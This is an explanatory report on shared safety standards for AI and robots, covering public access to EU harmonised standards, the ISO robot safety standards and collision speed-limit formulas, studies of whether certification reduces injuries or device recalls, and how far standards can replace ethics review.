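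In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make these bodies' procedures more open. Her suggestions for doing so don't oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything.

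### Who may read them

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling their texts, including drafts. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue page from the German standards body DIN, lists the German edition of the EN 18286 draft at €149.80 or more. That is a minor expense for a large supplier, but a patients' group that wanted to compare seven or eight drafts could spend over a thousand euros before writing its first comment.

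The EU Court of Justice has limited the secrecy of finished standards. In 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled for the groups, holding that people must have free access to the law and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards.

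The Commission reads the ruling as making a European standard free only once it is cited in the Official Journal, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. On this reading, the ruling began to cover EN 18286 in October 2026, and anyone could ask the Commission for a copy. It still does not cover prEN 18228 or the other drafts. The Commission also says it must refuse requests for drafts and minutes, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

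The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, was less sure about the minutes. Anjinho noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards. The Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, so a future court could decide either way.

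The Commission's reading is unfortunate for the patients' group, which could get the text free once the wording was fixed but might have to pay for it while the group could still suggest changes. CEN and CENELEC accept that the 2024 judgment limits their copyright policy, which otherwise still governs who may copy and distribute a standard. The Commission has said that anyone proposing to publish the committee's documents would first have to consider the effect on the standards bodies' business model. The Commission already gives these bodies grants to draft the AI standards, so it could try to make free access to the drafts a condition of the next grant.

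## What safety rules do different robots already share?

Robots share more safety rules than AI systems do. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, gives all robot designers the same method, and most industrial and service robots also have a detailed standard. ISO is drafting a common standard, ISO 25874, for robots that the detailed standards don't cover. Makers can often share a formula or test method for setting numerical limits, but the limit itself depends on the robot, what it carries and which part of a person's body it could hit.

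### A common method and two detailed standards

Under ISO 12100, designers deal with each hazard in a fixed order. They first try to remove it by changing the design, then add safeguards such as barriers or sensors, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. This order works for any machine, although the standard covers harm to people but not to property, domestic animals or the environment.

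The draft revision of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, covers several hazards with the same set of clauses. According to the contents list in iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a page from a company that sells standards, the section on people's awareness of robots has clauses on design, safeguards, information for users and checks that the measures work. The sections on static electricity, the robot's shape and autonomous decisions have the same clauses. For example, hotel guests might not hear a quiet towel-delivery robot coming round a corner. The designer could make the robot light and slow, add a scanner that stops it in front of a guest, and tell the hotel not to run it in dark corridors. The committee could reuse the method of ISO 12100, but it still had to choose suitable measures for each hazard.

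The draft also covers mental stress and data privacy, which have little to do with moving parts. The British standard BS 8611 covers ethical hazards more broadly.

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. It has two parts because a robot arm needs a tool and a task before it can do useful work. Part 1 covers the arm, which ANSI's *Robotics* (2025) describes as "an incomplete machine". Part 2 covers the whole application, from design and installation to disposal, according to iTeh's *Robotics* (2025). The maker can test the arm's brakes once for all its customers, but a bakery and a car factory that buy the same arm each need an assessment of the finished installation.

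Safety requirements vary even among industrial robots. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, says the new edition sorts robots into two classes. Class 1 robots can have less reliable control systems, usually at performance level b, the second lowest of five levels. Most industrial robots are in class 2 and must meet higher requirements.

The table shows what each standard covers. Some of the exclusions for ISO 10218 come from *Robotics* (2025), a catalogue entry from ISS, the Serbian standards body.

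| Standard | Scope | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment and risk reduction for all machines | Damage to property, domestic animals and the environment |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their applications | Medical, military and police robots; use under water, in the air or in space; robots that the public can reach; lifting people; dangerous loads, such as molten metal |
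| ISO 13482 (draft revision) | Service robots in homes and businesses | Industrial and medical robots |

The robotics committee also writes rules for equipment that different robots have to connect to. In June 2026, ISO listed a new project on how robots should work with lifts and automatic doors. Hotel and hospital robots may carry very different loads, but both have to call a lift and get out before the doors close, so a common rule would be useful. The committee has also published safety management requirements for organisations that provide services with robots. These cover how the organisation works, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI.

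### Is the new ISO 13482 available?

The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. According to BSI's *Robotics*, it is being revised because service robots have since become more numerous and varied. National bodies voted on a draft in late 2024. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still described the text as in the approval phase.

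The new edition of ISO 13482 was still unpublished according to a guide for Robot Magazine, which Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised on 21 September. However, the testing company Intertek already calls it "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a page advertising a webinar. Intertek may simply have expected publication in 2026. Before relying on the new text, a maker should check ISO's own catalogue, which is stronger evidence than Intertek's label.

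The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of NSAI, the Irish standards body, so European makers have little time left. An annex to the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 relates its clauses to the Regulation, but the standard would still have to pass a European assessment before it could give a presumption of conformity. That assessment is a real obstacle. NSAI reports that assessors processed 243 requests between March 2024 and March 2025 and found 198 of the standards non-compliant, which delayed their revision.

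The Regulation itself sets some rules that apply to very different robots. An autonomous mobile machine must send alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. It must also travel safely within a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. Like the rule "reach a safe state", these rules suit both farm and warehouse robots because they leave the details to each maker.

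### ISO 25874, a default for the remaining robots

Some robots fit neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482. One example would be a robot that drives around a closed warehouse at night and photographs the shelves. ISO 10218 applies to robots with a manipulator, usually an arm, that has at least three axes of movement, and this robot has no arm. ISO 13482 is a poor fit because the robot works in an industrial building. Its maker would have only ISO 12100 and any applicable type B standards to follow.

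According to the proposal in BSI's *Safety requirements common to industrial and service robotics*, ISO 25874 is needed mainly because developers keep inventing robots and uses that the existing standards don't address. It also cites confusion caused by gaps and overlaps between these standards, and studies and numerous ballots that identified a need for a common standard.

The proposed ISO 25874 would contain requirements common to industrial and service robots. It would be a type B1 standard, which deals with safety aspects rather than safeguards. Under the proposal, a robot is industrial if it works somewhere that excludes the public or restricts public access. People of any age or ability may use a service robot, which can work almost anywhere.

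According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the standard would not apply to:

- robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 covers
- medical robots
- military robots
- flying robots
- commercial and industrial floor cleaners
- robots that lift or transport people

It would also leave out some hazards of the robots it does cover, including those from extreme climates and freezers, explosive or corrosive surroundings, nuclear sites, radiation, climbing, and work on or under water. Special hygiene needs, dangerous loads and noise are also outside its scope.

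A standard that omits a hazard affects a robot's maker less than one that excludes the robot entirely. If the warehouse robot worked in a cold store, its maker could presumably still use ISO 25874 for collisions and battery faults, but would need to go back to ISO 12100 for the effect of the cold on the brakes. The maker of a robot that lifts people could not use ISO 25874 at all.

A default standard for what industrial and service robots have in common can sensibly exclude most of them. The robots that most need common requirements are those without a more specific standard. Robots under ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 already have their own requirements, and with a second set, manufacturers would have to compare two texts for every hazard.

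More detailed standards can also take precedence over the default as they appear. In June 2026, ISO listed drafts for industrial mobile robots and for robots that must actively balance to stay upright. The first might eventually cover the warehouse robot. ISO 25874 names only the two existing type C standards in its exclusions, but a type C standard takes precedence over a type B standard anyway. Overlaps seem quite possible, for example if both standards had requirements for brakes, although BSI reproduces a claim that a type B1 standard will have no overlaps or conflicts with type C standards. If there were an overlap, the maker would know to follow the type C standard.

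ISO 25874 should fill gaps better than it removes the overlap between ISO 10218 and ISO 13482. According to Le Fil Robotique, the same humanoid robot may fall under different standards on a production line and in a service role. A company selling the robot for both uses would still have to deal with both standards, and ISO 25874 would exclude the robot.

The committee will also find it hard to set shared thresholds. The warehouse robot works around trained adults, but another robot under the same standard might be used near a toddler, and a contact limit safe for the toddler could make the warehouse robot too slow to be useful.

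The work is at an early stage. British comments on the proposal closed on 12 June 2025, according to MTA, a manufacturing trade association, and DIN's *Robotics* gives 12 August as the project's start date. Comments on the first working draft closed on 4 January 2026, according to *Robotics — Safety requirements* from DPS, the Albanian standards body. Study of a second working draft began on 21 April, according to ISS's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, and comments on it had closed by June. The draft still has to go through the committee and a vote by the national bodies. If the project takes 36 months, the longest of ISO's usual timetables, the standard will come out in August 2028.

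### One formula, several speed limits

Collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, share a safety specification that includes numerical limits. ISO published it as ISO/TS 15066 in 2016 and has since incorporated its content into ISO 10218-2. IBF Solutions lists three ways these robots can work with people: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot keeps its distance, or the robot limits the force of any contact.

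A robot that keeps its distance from people must be able to stop before it reaches them. In the simplest version of this rule, its speed towards a person must not exceed the distance between them divided by its stopping time. If the robot is 1 metre away and needs half a second to stop, it may approach at up to 2 metres per second. A real installation needs a larger margin because the person may be walking towards the robot. The rule needs hardly any data about the human body, so it should be fairly easy to reuse across different robots.

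A robot that may touch people needs much more data. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), the limits draw on a study in Mainz that tested pain in 100 people at 29 places on the body. The specification then treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. The energy of the collision compresses the spring until the two stop moving relative to each other. Setting the two energies equal gives

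½μv² = F²/2k

and therefore

v = F/√(μk)

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F the permitted force and k the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass, μ, is the product of the robot's mass and the body part's mass, divided by their sum. In the specification, the robot's mass is the mass of everything it carries plus half the mass of its moving parts.

InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, gives a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for hands and fingers and 10 to 35 for different parts of the torso. ISO/TS 15066 gives 25 for the chest. It allows a force of 280 newtons on either the hand or the chest in a brief collision, and assigns a mass of 0.6 kg to the hand and 40 kg to the chest. The following results are for a robot that counts as 10 kg.

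| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted force, F | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness, k | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| Reduced mass, μ | 0.57 kg | 8 kg |
| Speed limit, v | 1.36 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| Speed limit if the robot counts as 20 kg | 1.34 m/s | 0.48 m/s |

The robot may hit a hand at more than twice the speed allowed for a chest. A hand is so light that the robot pushes it aside, while a chest mostly stays in place and absorbs most of the energy. This outweighs the effect of the hand's stiffness, which is three times the chest's and would by itself lower the limit. If the robot can reach both, it must keep to the lower limit. An installer who wants a faster robot could perhaps rearrange the workstation so that only hands are within reach.

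The last row of the table shows that adding 10 kg to the robot's load barely changes the limit for the hand but lowers the limit for the chest by almost a quarter. Reusing the calculation for the old load would therefore be nearly right for a workstation where the robot could touch only hands, but badly wrong for one where the robot could hit somebody in the chest.

These limits assume that the body part can move away. If the robot traps a hand against a table, the permitted force falls to 140 newtons. Treating the trapped hand as fixed makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's full 10 kg, and the formula then gives a safe speed of only 0.16 metres per second. This is a rough estimate because the motors may keep pushing after the impact, but it suggests that moving a table could cut the safe speed to about an eighth without any change to the robot.

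The formula also ignores the shape of whatever hits the person. Control Design gives the example of a weak robot holding a knife, which could injure someone with very little force. ISO/TS 15066 separately limits pressure, which helps with hard edges and corners, but no sensible speed limit would make a bare blade safe to run into. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), published by the German accident insurers' association DGUV, recommends that designers minimize contact and, where necessary, combine force limits with conventional safeguards such as light curtains and scanners.

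### Sharing the limits more widely

ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to robots outside industry, although iTeh's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) notes that its principles can be useful for them. A maker of care-home robots could reuse the formula but would need lower force values, because the volunteers in the Mainz study were healthy adults, and a blow that only hurts a factory worker could break a frail resident's wrist.

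ISO is trying to extend the use of contact safety data from robots to other machines. In June 2025 it began work on ISO 15066-1, on thresholds for physical contact with "robots or moving machine parts", according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*. A person's hand can tolerate the same blow from a robot arm as from a sliding machine door, so it makes sense to collect the medical data once.

An older project suggests that agreement could take a long time. In late 2018, national bodies voted on ISO 21260, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical safety data for physical contacts* (2018), a draft standard with contact data for machinery in general. By 2025 the committee had reduced it to a draft technical report, without requirements. That version went back to the committee in February 2026, according to iTeh's catalogue entry for *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts*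 (2025), which doesn't give the reasons. More than seven years after the vote, machine makers still had no common set of limits.

### Shared tests and the COVR toolkit

Installers need to measure the force of a collision as well as calculate it. They typically let the robot hit a device that contains a spring and a force sensor. DGUV (2022) explains that the spring may not be as stiff as the body part it represents, so the installer has to convert the result. According to the formula, at the same speed and reduced mass, a device with a spring as stiff as a hand would record about 1.7 times as much force as one with a spring as stiff as a chest. Two laboratories with different springs could therefore get different results for the same robot unless they used a common conversion. ISO lists a published standard on measuring forces and pressures when robots touch people.

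The EU-funded COVR project made test methods like this easier to find and use. Its free online toolkit sorts test protocols by the kind of robot and by "safety skill", something the robot must be able to do to protect people, such as keeping a safe distance or limiting contact energy. The developer of a packaging robot might select robot arms and contact energy, and then get step-by-step instructions for preparing the equipment, running the test and recording the results.

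The developer would start with a risk assessment that identified where the arm could hit somebody, then measure the force and pressure at those places. The protocol provides the test method, while the limits come from a standard such as ISO/TS 15066 or from the risk assessment. This makes the protocol easy to reuse for another arm. It is probably most helpful to a small company without a safety laboratory, which would otherwise have to buy several standards and work out a test from them. But a developer who overlooked the danger to the chest could follow the protocol perfectly and test only the force and pressure on the hands.

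ISO has a similar collection of tests for the personal care robots that ISO 13482 covers. iTeh's *ISO/TC 299/WG 2* describes some tests as "universal", meaning they apply to all these robots, and others as only for certain types, such as wearable robots. The manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment, and may decide that other tests are acceptable. Two manufacturers could run the same universal test with different loads or speeds, so a care home comparing their robots would need to see the settings as well as the results.

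## Do products built to shared standards turn out safer?

American workplaces that obtained a health and safety certificate later had about 20% fewer injuries than similar workplaces, according to the best study available. Other studies found smaller effects or none, and nobody seems to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 certificates reduce harm from AI. Medical devices give some reason to be careful about reusing one product's evidence for another, because devices cleared for being similar to an earlier device with serious faults were much more likely to have serious faults themselves.

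### Were certified firms safer to begin with?

A buyer choosing a supplier only needs to know whether certified firms are safer on average, but a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs to know whether certification itself makes firms safer. Certified firms could be safer simply because careful firms are more likely to apply for a certificate. Researchers call this a selection effect.

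Suppose there are 100 factories of the same size. The 50 careful ones each have 2 injuries a year, and the 50 careless ones each have 6. Forty careful and ten careless factories get a certificate, which doesn't change how they work.

| | Careful factories | Careless factories | Average injuries per factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 40 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Not certified | 10 | 40 | 5.2 |

The certified factories have 46% fewer injuries, although the certificate didn't prevent any. A buyer could still use the certificate to find a safer supplier, but a government that made the other 50 factories apply would pay for many audits without preventing any injuries.

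Trade associations often quote such comparisons. The American Chemistry Council says companies in its Responsible Care programme have a worker safety record more than four times better than the average for US manufacturing. This may well be true, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the programme caused.

### Injuries before and after certification

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tried to separate the two effects for OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation works and sets no limit on harm. They combined certification records with official US injury data for 1995 to 2016, matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones, and compared how injuries changed at both. For example, if injuries fell from 10 to 6 at a certified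 site and from 10 to 7.5 at its match, they would attribute only the 20% difference between 7.5 and 6 to certification.

They found an effect of the same size for all injuries and illnesses. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%. There was also a selection effect. In LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview about an earlier version of the study, the chair of ISO's health and safety committee said that each additional injury or illness lowered a site's odds of adopting the standard within two years by 21%.

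The researchers had records of just over 1,300 certifications but focused on roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. BSI and LRQA are enthusiastic about the result, but both sell certification. The injury data are fairly good, because employers must by law answer the government's survey. Matching can't rule out every other cause, though, because a site that hires a determined safety manager might improve and apply for a certificate in the same year. The estimate for the most severe injuries was also imprecise, which matters for AI because people worry most about rare, severe harm.

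Evidence from Spain is less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified firms with 3,249 uncertified ones. The certified firms had fewer minor and serious accidents, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. They also had 0.59 fatal accidents per 1,000 employees, against 0.05 in the other firms, a statistically significant difference. This may be because certification was more common in dangerous industries. The study also compared firms at only one point in time, so it could not show whether their accident rates changed after certification.

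Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, studied the successor to OHSAS 18001 by comparing certified and uncertified Korean manufacturing workplaces in 652 matched pairs. Safety representatives at certified workplaces gave higher ratings to management's commitment and workers' participation, but there was no significant difference in injuries or deaths. But the study may have been too small to confirm an effect like the American one, since certified workplaces averaged 27% fewer injuries than the others (0.24 compared with 0.33). It also used data from only one survey, so the researchers couldn't check whether the paired workplaces had been equally safe before certification.

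ISO 9001, the quality standard with the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001, may slightly improve safety as a side effect. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that injury rates fell slightly after companies adopted the standard, although the total cost of injuries did not. A review, *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, found that some studies of health and safety standards showed a positive effect and others showed none. The American study of OHSAS 18001 probably deserves the most weight because it followed injuries at the same sites over several years, but a 20% reduction is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

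These standards deal with injuries to workers on the company's own site, which someone has to record. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the person harmed may be elsewhere. If an AI tool underrates the symptoms of a patient in another organisation's hospital, the tool's supplier may never hear about it, and mistakes that nobody reports to the company are harder to correct through a management system.

### Outside checks in the chemical industry

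The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has a closer precedent in Responsible Care, a self-regulation program that American chemical companies set up in 1988, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that taking part reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69%, or by about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year. Because companies chose whether to join, the study relied on the fact that those under pressure from pollution regulators were more likely to do so. This method works only if that pressure didn't also make plants safer directly. That assumption is debatable, because a company under pressure might tighten all of its procedures at once.

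For years the programme had no independent checks. Campaigners who tested it in 1998 found that only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share information the programme required. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) compared 1,460 plants inside and outside the programme between 1995 and 2010, and found that the requirement had no significant effect on accidents, including fatal ones.

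Li and colleagues suggest that chemical plants follow safety rules out of self-interest, whether or not they are audited. They also cite some evidence that pollution fell after certification began. The difference makes sense because an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Many harms from AI are like pollution in that they fall on people who neither made nor bought the product. Outside audits might therefore help more with AI than they did with chemical accidents, if auditors check for those harms.

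### Medical devices that rely on earlier devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all medical devices through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The maker of an infusion pump with a new battery might compare it with last year's pump and test the battery, without running a clinical trial. This reuses evidence, although the maker relies on the regulator's earlier decision as much as on any test result.

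The new device can then serve as a predicate itself. After ten small changes, the latest pump may differ a good deal from the first, even though each closely resembled the one before. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* calls this "predicate creep" and links it to failures of metal hip implants and surgical meshes. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the meshes' family tree and found 11 with more than 100 descendants each, including one from before 1976 with 183. None of the 11 had clinical data in the FDA's public summaries, and most had no public summary at all.

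Recalls suggest that faults can pass from predicates to the devices based on them. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices with a Class I recall, which the FDA uses for faults likely to cause serious harm or death. About 44% had predicates that had also had a Class I recall. Devices with recalled predicates were more than six times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices whose predicates had not been recalled, according to ScienceBlog's *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices*. Part of this difference may come from the type of device, since a heart pump is riskier than a thermometer whatever its predicate.

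The same chains can also be evidence of safety. In a companion study that MedTech Dive reported, devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. When a device has been in use for twenty years, its faults have had time to appear, so its record is a better basis for a new product than the record of a device released last year.

The selection effect also undermines a possible defence of the 510(k) route, that devices on the stricter route, premarket approval, have more recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimated that 12.6% of 510(k) devices had a recall within nine years, compared with 32.0% of devices with premarket approval, but the FDA sends the riskiest devices down the stricter route. The same problem affects a common criticism of 510(k), that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 were of 510(k) devices, as quoted in *How Does Medical Device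 Regulation Perform*. The 510(k) route handled more than nine tenths of applications at around that time, so 71% of serious recalls is less than its share.

### AI devices on the same route

More than a third of the AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 trace back to a first predicate (an earlier device used as a comparison for clearance) that had no AI, according to *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023). For example, a program that finds tumours might descend from one that only displayed scans. The old program's record would be good evidence that the images appear correctly, but not that the new program recognises a tumour.

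Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). Roughly 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance.

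A newer analysis supports the same conclusion, but with less certainty. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that a typical device's recall risk in its first year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely.

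Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A fault leads to a recall only if somebody notices it, and a company that monitors its product well may recall it more often than a careless competitor. Patient outcomes would be a better measure, but very few AI medical devices have been tested on them, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

The comparison with AI standards holds only in part, because a 510(k) applicant compares its product with one earlier product, while a maker using a shared standard would normally have to pass a written test. The closer parallel is a supplier giving its test results to another company, as the Appia Foundation plans. The device studies suggest that the second company should test its own product and also check whether the supplier's component has since caused problems elsewhere.

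### What would show whether AI standards work?

There is still little evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, as *LAAF* (2026) notes. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust, but a company can gain all three without having fewer accidents. Audit files won't show whether accidents fell either, because certification mainly produces a decision on conformity, with supporting evidence and a list of shortcomings, as *CEDAR-42001* (2026) explains. NIST's framework would be even harder to evaluate because it has no certificates, so there is no record of which companies follow it or when they started.

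A study of ISO/IEC 42001 could use the same design as Viswanathan and colleagues. Researchers would get the date and scope of each certificate from certification bodies, then match each certified product with an uncertified one that had a similar purpose, number of users and record of incidents. They would compare how the incident rates changed over the following years. For the hospital triage tool, the rate might be the share of urgent patients it ranked as able to wait.

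Hospital records would give a fairer count of incidents than suppliers' own reports. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to monitor their systems, so a certified supplier might report more incidents simply because it looked for them. For products without such records, researchers would need a common definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites the OECD's 2025 reporting framework, which has 29 criteria and could be a starting point.

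The study would also have to be large. If an uncertified tool underrated 1% of urgent patients and certification cut this to 0.8%, researchers would need about 35,000 urgent patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because a single tool tends to make the same mistake with many patients. In a stronger design, a government could remove selection bias by offering to pay for certification, choosing among the applicants by lottery, and comparing the winners with the losers.

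### One flawed rule, a hundred faulty products

Shared standards could make the worst case worse even if they made the average product safer. Suppose 100 companies make robots that stop when a camera detects a person, and each company writes its own test. If each has a 5% chance of forgetting to include wheelchair users, about five products will have that gap. If one committee with the same 5% chance writes the test for everybody, there is a 95% chance that no product has the gap and a 5% chance that all 100 do.

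The expected number of faulty products is five in both cases. A good committee would probably forget less often than a single company, which would lower that number. But every product could still fail in the same way, leaving buyers with no safer robot to switch to. A shared fault would also be harder to notice. If only five robots drove into wheelchairs, people would ask what the other 95 did differently.

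Supporters of shared standards reply that a committee can fix a gap in a shared test once, and every maker can then use the new version. If 100 companies had 100 different tests, somebody would have to find and fix the gap in each. This is a real advantage, but publishing a better test doesn't change the robots already in use. Their makers still have to learn about the correction, repeat the test, repair the product and get the repair to their customers.

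Safety problems in medical devices can be slow to correct. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, a 2023 study, found that 48% of the devices it examined with Class I recalls later served as predicates for new devices. Under US rules, a recall does not automatically prevent this. Lee and colleagues found that 59% of the recalls of AI devices were still open when their study ended, and 20 had been open for more than three years.

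Software fixes could work better, since a supplier can update every robot overnight, although a bad update would spread just as fast. The supplier would first need to know which products depended on the faulty test or component. A public register could list them, and certificates could lapse if makers did not retest their products with the corrected test by a set date. Makers would also need a duty to report gaps they found in the shared test. Otherwise, a company that noticed the test left out wheelchair users might fix its own robot and keep the discovery from its competitors to gain an advantage.

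## How much ethics review can a shared standard replace?

A shared standard can replace the questions in an ethics review that have the same answer for almost every product, such as whether people should be able to stop a robot or know that they are talking to a machine. It is a poor way to decide whether a particular system is worth building, who should bear the remaining risk, or how many mistakes are acceptable. Most published standards on AI ethics give reviewers a list of hazards, a procedure or a description of the skills they need, rather than answers to these questions.

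The argument for replacing review with standards has three premises:

1. Many ethical questions recur from one product to the next.
2. A committee can settle a recurring question once, for all products.
3. An engineer or auditor can check that a product follows the settled answer, without an ethics panel.

If all of this were true of every ethical question, a maker could follow the standard and skip the review, which would save a lot of work. Stanford University's ethics board, for example, has at least two academics read every research proposal it receives.

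### Do the same questions recur?

The Stanford board, called the Ethics and Society Review, has examined AI research proposals since 2020, before the university releases funding. It reviews grants from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, which reported on more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, in comments to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, loss of privacy in 45% and harm from the tool's errors in 34%. A standard on these five topics would cover much of what the reviewers discuss.

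But the same topic can raise different questions in different projects. Inequality was a concern both for a project to diagnose certain cancers and for one to help teachers adapt lessons to individual students. Panellists worried that the cancer tool would reproduce existing racial and economic disparities in treatment, and that insurers might use its results to refuse claims. With the teaching tool, the concerns were that struggling students would get unsuitable material and that teachers with little experience of technology would be at a disadvantage. A rule about insurance claims would not help those teachers. Stanford HAI recommends judging a technology in the setting where people will use it, and expects the list of common issues to change as AI research does.

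### What a default can settle for a home-care robot

Suppose a home-care agency wants to put a robot in the homes of older people who live alone. The robot fetches things, reminds people to take their medicine and calls for help if its camera detects a fall. Relatives can also look through the camera. One client is an 84-year-old man whose daughter lives two hours away.

Some questions about this robot have answers that would suit nearly any robot in any home.

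| Question | Default requirement | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can he stop the robot? | A button and a spoken command bring it to a safe state | Try both while the robot is moving | Whether his daughter may restart it from her phone |
| Can investigators find out what went wrong? | The robot logs its movements, commands and alarms | Stage an incident and read the log | Whether the log includes video, and who may watch it |
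| Do people know they are dealing with a machine? | The robot tells them at the start of a call or conversation | Listen to its first sentence | What to do if he has dementia and forgets |
| Can he tell when somebody is watching? | A light and a sound come on with the remote camera | Connect to the camera from outside | Whether anyone should be able to watch him at all |

These defaults don't need an ethics panel because hardly anybody would defend the opposite, such as a robot that its user can't stop. Once a committee has debated the wording, a technician can test the result in an afternoon. The agency would still need to discuss the last column with the man and his daughter.

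A default is much less useful for deciding whether the robot should be in a client's home at all. The agency may want the robot so that a carer can visit once a day instead of twice. A client who dislikes having strangers in the house might welcome this. For a client who talks to nobody else all day, it could be a serious loss, even if the robot met every requirement. Legislatures sometimes settle such questions for a whole category of uses, as the EU did when it banned social scoring by AI. But a ban makes sense only for uses that are nearly always wrong, and robotic home care isn't one of them.

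The agency also has to decide who bears the remaining risk. The agency saves the carer's wages, while the man risks the robot knocking him over or missing a fall. Limits on contact force make a collision less dangerous, but they don't determine whether the agency should pay for an alarm pendant as a backup, or whether he can refuse the robot without losing his other care.

The acceptable error rate is just as hard to standardise. Suppose the agency has 1,000 clients, who each fall once a year, and must choose between two settings for the fall detector. The numbers are invented, but most detectors involve this kind of trade-off.

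| Setting | Missed falls per year | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 50 | 30,000 |
| Less sensitive | 200 | 2,000 |

The more sensitive setting catches 150 more falls but raises 28,000 more false alarms, or about 187 for each extra fall. Clients bear most of the harm from missed falls, while relatives and carers have to get up at night for false alarms. An agency that pays for every call-out has a reason to prefer the less sensitive setting. Clients might also disagree with each other. Someone who can't get up from the floor would probably want the sensitive setting, but someone steady on their feet might unplug the robot after repeated false alarms. The detector could also work badly for people who use wheelchairs without this showing in the averages.

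*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that Europe's harmonised standards will leave choices like this to providers and, in the end, to the authorities that enforce the AI Act. A standard could still require providers to measure and publish both kinds of error at each setting, so that whoever makes the choice can see how it affects them.

### Can someone check the answers without a panel?

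A technician can test a stop button without any training in ethics. Checking that a maker hasn't overlooked a problem is harder, because an overlooked problem won't be on the maker's form. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, provides some evidence on how often this happens. Applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and ethics experts then reviewed the proposals likely to be funded.

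*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) compares the ethical issues that applicants and experts identified in 4,936 proposals, all of which the experts approved only on conditions. The applicants identified 8,002 issues and the experts identified 18,283. In the physical sciences and engineering, which include most robotics, the experts found more than three times as many issues as the applicants. The gap was largest for work outside the EU and for environment, health and safety.

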